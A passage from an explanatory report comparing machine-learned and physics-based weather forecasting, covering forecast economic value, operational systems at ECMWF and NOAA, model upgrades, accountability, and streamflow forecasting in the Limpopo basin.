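| 10 | 950 | 2,000 (never protect) | 0.58 |
| 50 | 2,350 | 2,000 (never protect) | −0.35 |

The value peaks when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, here 2 percent. Someone with very cheap protection should use it every day rather than risk the six misses, and someone with expensive protection would spend too much on false alarms.

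An ensemble serves a wider range of users than a single forecast because each user can choose the probability at which to act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a data-driven ensemble with a single forecast. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the ensemble had positive value at cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for the single forecast.

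*GenCast* (2023), an early version of the paper on Google DeepMind's ensemble, applies the measure to relief supplies for extreme heat. If staging supplies costs a twentieth of the harm they prevent, a 5 percent chance of extreme heat justifies sending them. GenCast's forecasts had more value than those of ECMWF's ensemble at this ratio and at others, up to seven days ahead. The developers ran this test themselves, and it assumes that everyone follows the rule.

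### HRES, AIFS and the price of protection

*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare ECMWF's physics-based HRES with its data-driven AIFS in cities exposed to weather hazards. In some cities in southern Europe, HRES was worth more when protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, and AIFS was worth more when it was expensive. HRES correctly forecast more of the extremes, while AIFS produced fewer false alarms.

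The cost of protection can determine which of two models is more valuable. Suppose there are 20 extreme events over 1,000 days, and model A has 16 hits and 40 false alarms, while model B has 12 hits and 12 false alarms. Each miss costs 100, and users pay for a day of protection after every warning. If protection costs 5 a day, the total cost is 680 with model A and 920 with model B. If it costs 20 a day, the totals are 1,520 and 1,280. The totals are equal when protection costs 12.5 a day.

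The study also lets losses grow when a model misses several extremes in a row. For example, if the first missed day of a heatwave causes a loss of 100 and each further missed day doubles the previous day's loss, three missed days cause a total loss of 700 instead of 300. This favours the model with more hits. A separate penalty for the trust people lose after repeated false alarms favours the more cautious model. In the study, these assumptions often changed the conclusions that skill scores alone would suggest.

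The evidence for any one city is limited. According to the study's *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts*, the forecasts cover temperature and wind five days ahead for about one year, which is a short period for rare events. The team checked the forecasts against ERA5, a comparison that may favour AIFS.

Both systems have also changed since then. ECMWF has dropped HRES as a separate product, and Chantry and colleagues report that version 2 of AIFS smooths its forecasts less but has a slightly higher RMSE in places. Less smoothing could give AIFS more hits and more false alarms, so the old ranking may no longer hold. The study also compared only single forecasts. A user who can take protective action cheaply might gain as much by acting on a lower probability from an ensemble as by switching models.

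### What weather services run in late 2026

ECMWF runs AIFS as both a single forecast and an ensemble, alongside the physics-based IFS. By ECMWF's figures, the AIFS ensemble is more than ten times faster than the IFS ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that the objective is not to replace physics-based modelling. In a presentation to users, ECMWF (2026) said it is keeping the IFS because only the IFS supplies the full range of products at the resolution users need, and because standalone machine-learning systems are "not yet operationally proven".

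The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced three global systems in December 2025. AIGFS gives a single data-driven forecast, AIGEFS is a data-driven ensemble, and HGEFS pools AIGEFS with the physics-based ensemble, GEFS. If 6 of 30 physics-based members and 12 of 30 data-driven members predicted a flood-producing storm, the pooled probability would be 18/60, or 30 percent. In early tests, AIGEFS forecasts stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than GEFS forecasts, and HGEFS consistently outperformed both, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). HGEFS cannot run without GEFS, so the data-driven ensemble supplements the physics-based one.

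NOAA is still investing in physics-based models for local storms. In the first week of November 2026, the National Weather Service began using the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a regional model for North America that updates hourly. It replaces several older regional systems, and the service's director said it would help forecasters issue better warnings (CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026)).

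Other services also issue data-driven forecasts in real time. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) lists Germany's AICON and Canada's GEML. Canada still runs a physics-based model as part of its hybrid system. The fact that a service issues a data-driven forecast in real time does not show how much weight it gives that forecast when issuing warnings.

### How forecasters use the models

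The National Hurricane Center blends data-driven and physics-based models, and its forecasters decide what to tell the public. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters provide continuity when a model's output changes from one update to the next. They also use a storm's predicted track and wind speed to work out what hazards people will face.

EFAS and GloFAS, the European and global flood systems, now plot river flow predicted from the single forecast of AIFS, a machine-learning model, over the range from the physics-based IFS ensemble, according to ECMWF's slides. If the AIFS line lies well above that range, a forecaster has reason to look for a storm that the ensemble may have missed. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be, because both start from ECMWF's analysis and may share its errors.

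Forecasters also need to know each model's weaknesses. According to ECMWF's guidance, the first version of the AIFS ensemble has slightly too much spread, produces very small rain amounts far too often, and is less physically consistent than the IFS. Too much spread can raise the forecast probability of an extreme above its true value and lead people who act on low probabilities to act too often.

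Post-processing can remove some of these differences before a forecast reaches its users. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), raw IFS forecasts of wind speed had a considerably better CRPS than raw AIFS forecasts. After post-processing, the IFS was only slightly better at short lead times, and the difference shrank further as lead time increased. A service that corrects its forecasts locally may therefore gain little from choosing one model over the other for ordinary wind forecasts.

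### Observations and upgrades

Even a data-driven model with good past scores needs a steady supply of measurements to keep working, whether it starts from an analysis or directly from observations. Brennan credits better satellite and aircraft data, along with better models, for halving errors in hurricane intensity forecasts since Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Forecasters also need measurements to check a model's calibration.

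Data-driven models can also get worse when the analysis they start from improves. Before ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started several of these models from both the old and the new analysis between 21 January and 20 March. The new analysis was more accurate and improved the IFS forecasts. It made no clear difference to Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, but it made forecasts from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS version 1.1 worse.

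The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses. Fine-tuning fits a network to the peculiarities of one analysis, which an upgrade can remove. For example, if the old analysis was 1 °C too cold over sea ice, the network might have learned to add 1 °C. After an upgrade corrected the error, the network would still add 1 °C, making its forecasts too warm. In the actual test, GraphCast's forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because of changes to the treatment of sea ice.

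ECMWF had only five months of trial data from the new system with which to retrain AIFS. Chantry and colleagues found that using those data alone in the final stage of training either overfitted the network or failed to adapt it to the new conditions. Mixing them with older analyses worked better. With forecasts started from the new analysis, version 2 outperformed version 1.1. However, its Arctic temperature errors were still up to 30 percent larger than those of version 1.1 with the old analysis, when each was scored against its own starting analysis. The increase was smaller when the forecasts were scored against observations.

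ECMWF therefore had to upgrade the IFS and the AIFS ensemble on the same day. A national service that runs its own model from ECMWF's analysis faces the same problem and needs trial data, computing time and staff to retrain that model. The two-month test took place in the northern winter, so it could not show how the upgrade would affect European heatwaves or Atlantic hurricanes.

### Ownership, explanation and responsibility

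ECMWF stopped running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet when it upgraded the IFS. Their developers had published them openly, so ECMWF could test them in advance, and users can still run them on ECMWF's open data. NOAA went further and built AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, according to *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

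A service that receives only the forecasts from a company cannot retrain the model or rerun it on past storms. To rely on those forecasts for warnings, it would need advance notice of changes, an archive of forecasts from the current version and a fallback if the forecasts stop arriving. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told Meszaros that data-driven models can improve within months or even weeks. Frequent updates make the archive more important, because a good record from last season shows only how last season's version performed.

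Machine-learned forecasts are also hard to explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that it is uncomfortable to rely on DeepMind's model without knowing why it gets the right answer. Forecasters can still check whether its track agrees with the ridges and troughs that steer the storm, and they can look for impossible output. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), for example, describes a revision that removed negative rainfall. These checks can miss a forecast that is plausible but wrong.

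Responsibility is clearest where one public body issues the warning. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center are responsible for the official hurricane forecast whichever model they follow. Google refers WeatherNext users to official warnings but also shows them its own forecasts, so a resident could see a forecast of dry weather on their phone while an official flood warning is in force. A warning service needs to agree in advance with such companies on how its warnings will appear.

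### Evidence that forecasts change outcomes

Tests of AIFS, GenCast and Google's river models measure forecast accuracy, not evacuations, deaths or damage. Coverage figures do not measure these outcomes either. Google's figure of 700 million for Flood Hub is the number of people living in the river basins it covers, whether or not they ever receive a warning.

A flood forecast protects people only if a warning reaches them and they act in time, so improving how warnings reach people may help more than improving the model. Suppose a model predicts 60 percent of floods, warnings reach half of the people at risk, and 40 percent of those act in time. Then 12 percent of the people at risk are protected (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). Raising the share of floods predicted to 70 percent would protect 14 percent, while keeping the original model and reaching three-quarters of the people would protect 18 percent.

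*The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* (Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, 2025) reviews 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on the benefits of forecasts for farming, energy, transport and disaster management. Most of the studies use theoretical models, and fewer use observations or experiments. Estimates of the benefit differ by several orders of magnitude, even within the same part of a sector. The review supports the view that forecasts can be very valuable, but it gives no reliable figure for the added benefit of switching to a data-driven model.

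A stronger test would compare losses in similar places with and without a new warning service, adjusting for the size of each flood or storm. If a service has to expand in stages, choosing the order at random would make the comparison fairer. Farkas and colleagues call for more rigorous empirical studies, especially in low- and middle-income countries, because most existing research comes from rich ones.

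### Countries with few gauges and radars

Data-driven models reduce the equipment that poorer countries need for forecasting. A weather service can run an open model on ECMWF's free data without owning a supercomputer, and satellite-based nowcasts cover places without radar. But the service still needs local measurements to correct the forecasts, set warning thresholds and check whether its probabilities are reliable.

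The Limpopo basin in southern Africa shows how hard this can be for rivers. It covers about 408,000 km² in four countries and has at least 345 dams. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, had flow records from 68 stations, all in South Africa, and about 18 percent of the data were missing. They trained LSTMs on 53 of the stations and tested them on later years:

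| Inputs | Median NSE | Stations with negative NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-based rainfall (CHIRPS) | −0.38 | 41 |
| CHIRPS and ERA5-Land weather | −0.69 | 36 |
| ERA5-Land weather and catchment attributes | 0.11 | 16 |

Even the best network was barely more accurate at a typical station than a forecast that always gave the river's average flow, and at 16 stations it was worse. Tlhomole and colleagues point to dams, irrigation, dry climates and long periods without flow. The network's use of only 30 days of past weather may also have contributed. ECMWF's river model uses 180 days, and Google's 2024 model uses a year. The team did not test either of those global models or a process-based model on the same stations, so the result does not show which approach works best in the Limpopo.

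Local information helped at a station just below the Hartbeespoort Dam. A network trained on the whole basin had an NSE of 0.01 there, while one trained on that station alone reached 0.31. Adding satellite estimates of how far the reservoir was below its maximum level raised the score to 0.42. Training on a station requires a flow record from it, and Tlhomole and colleagues cite studies showing that the number of active river gauges worldwide has fallen since the 1980s.
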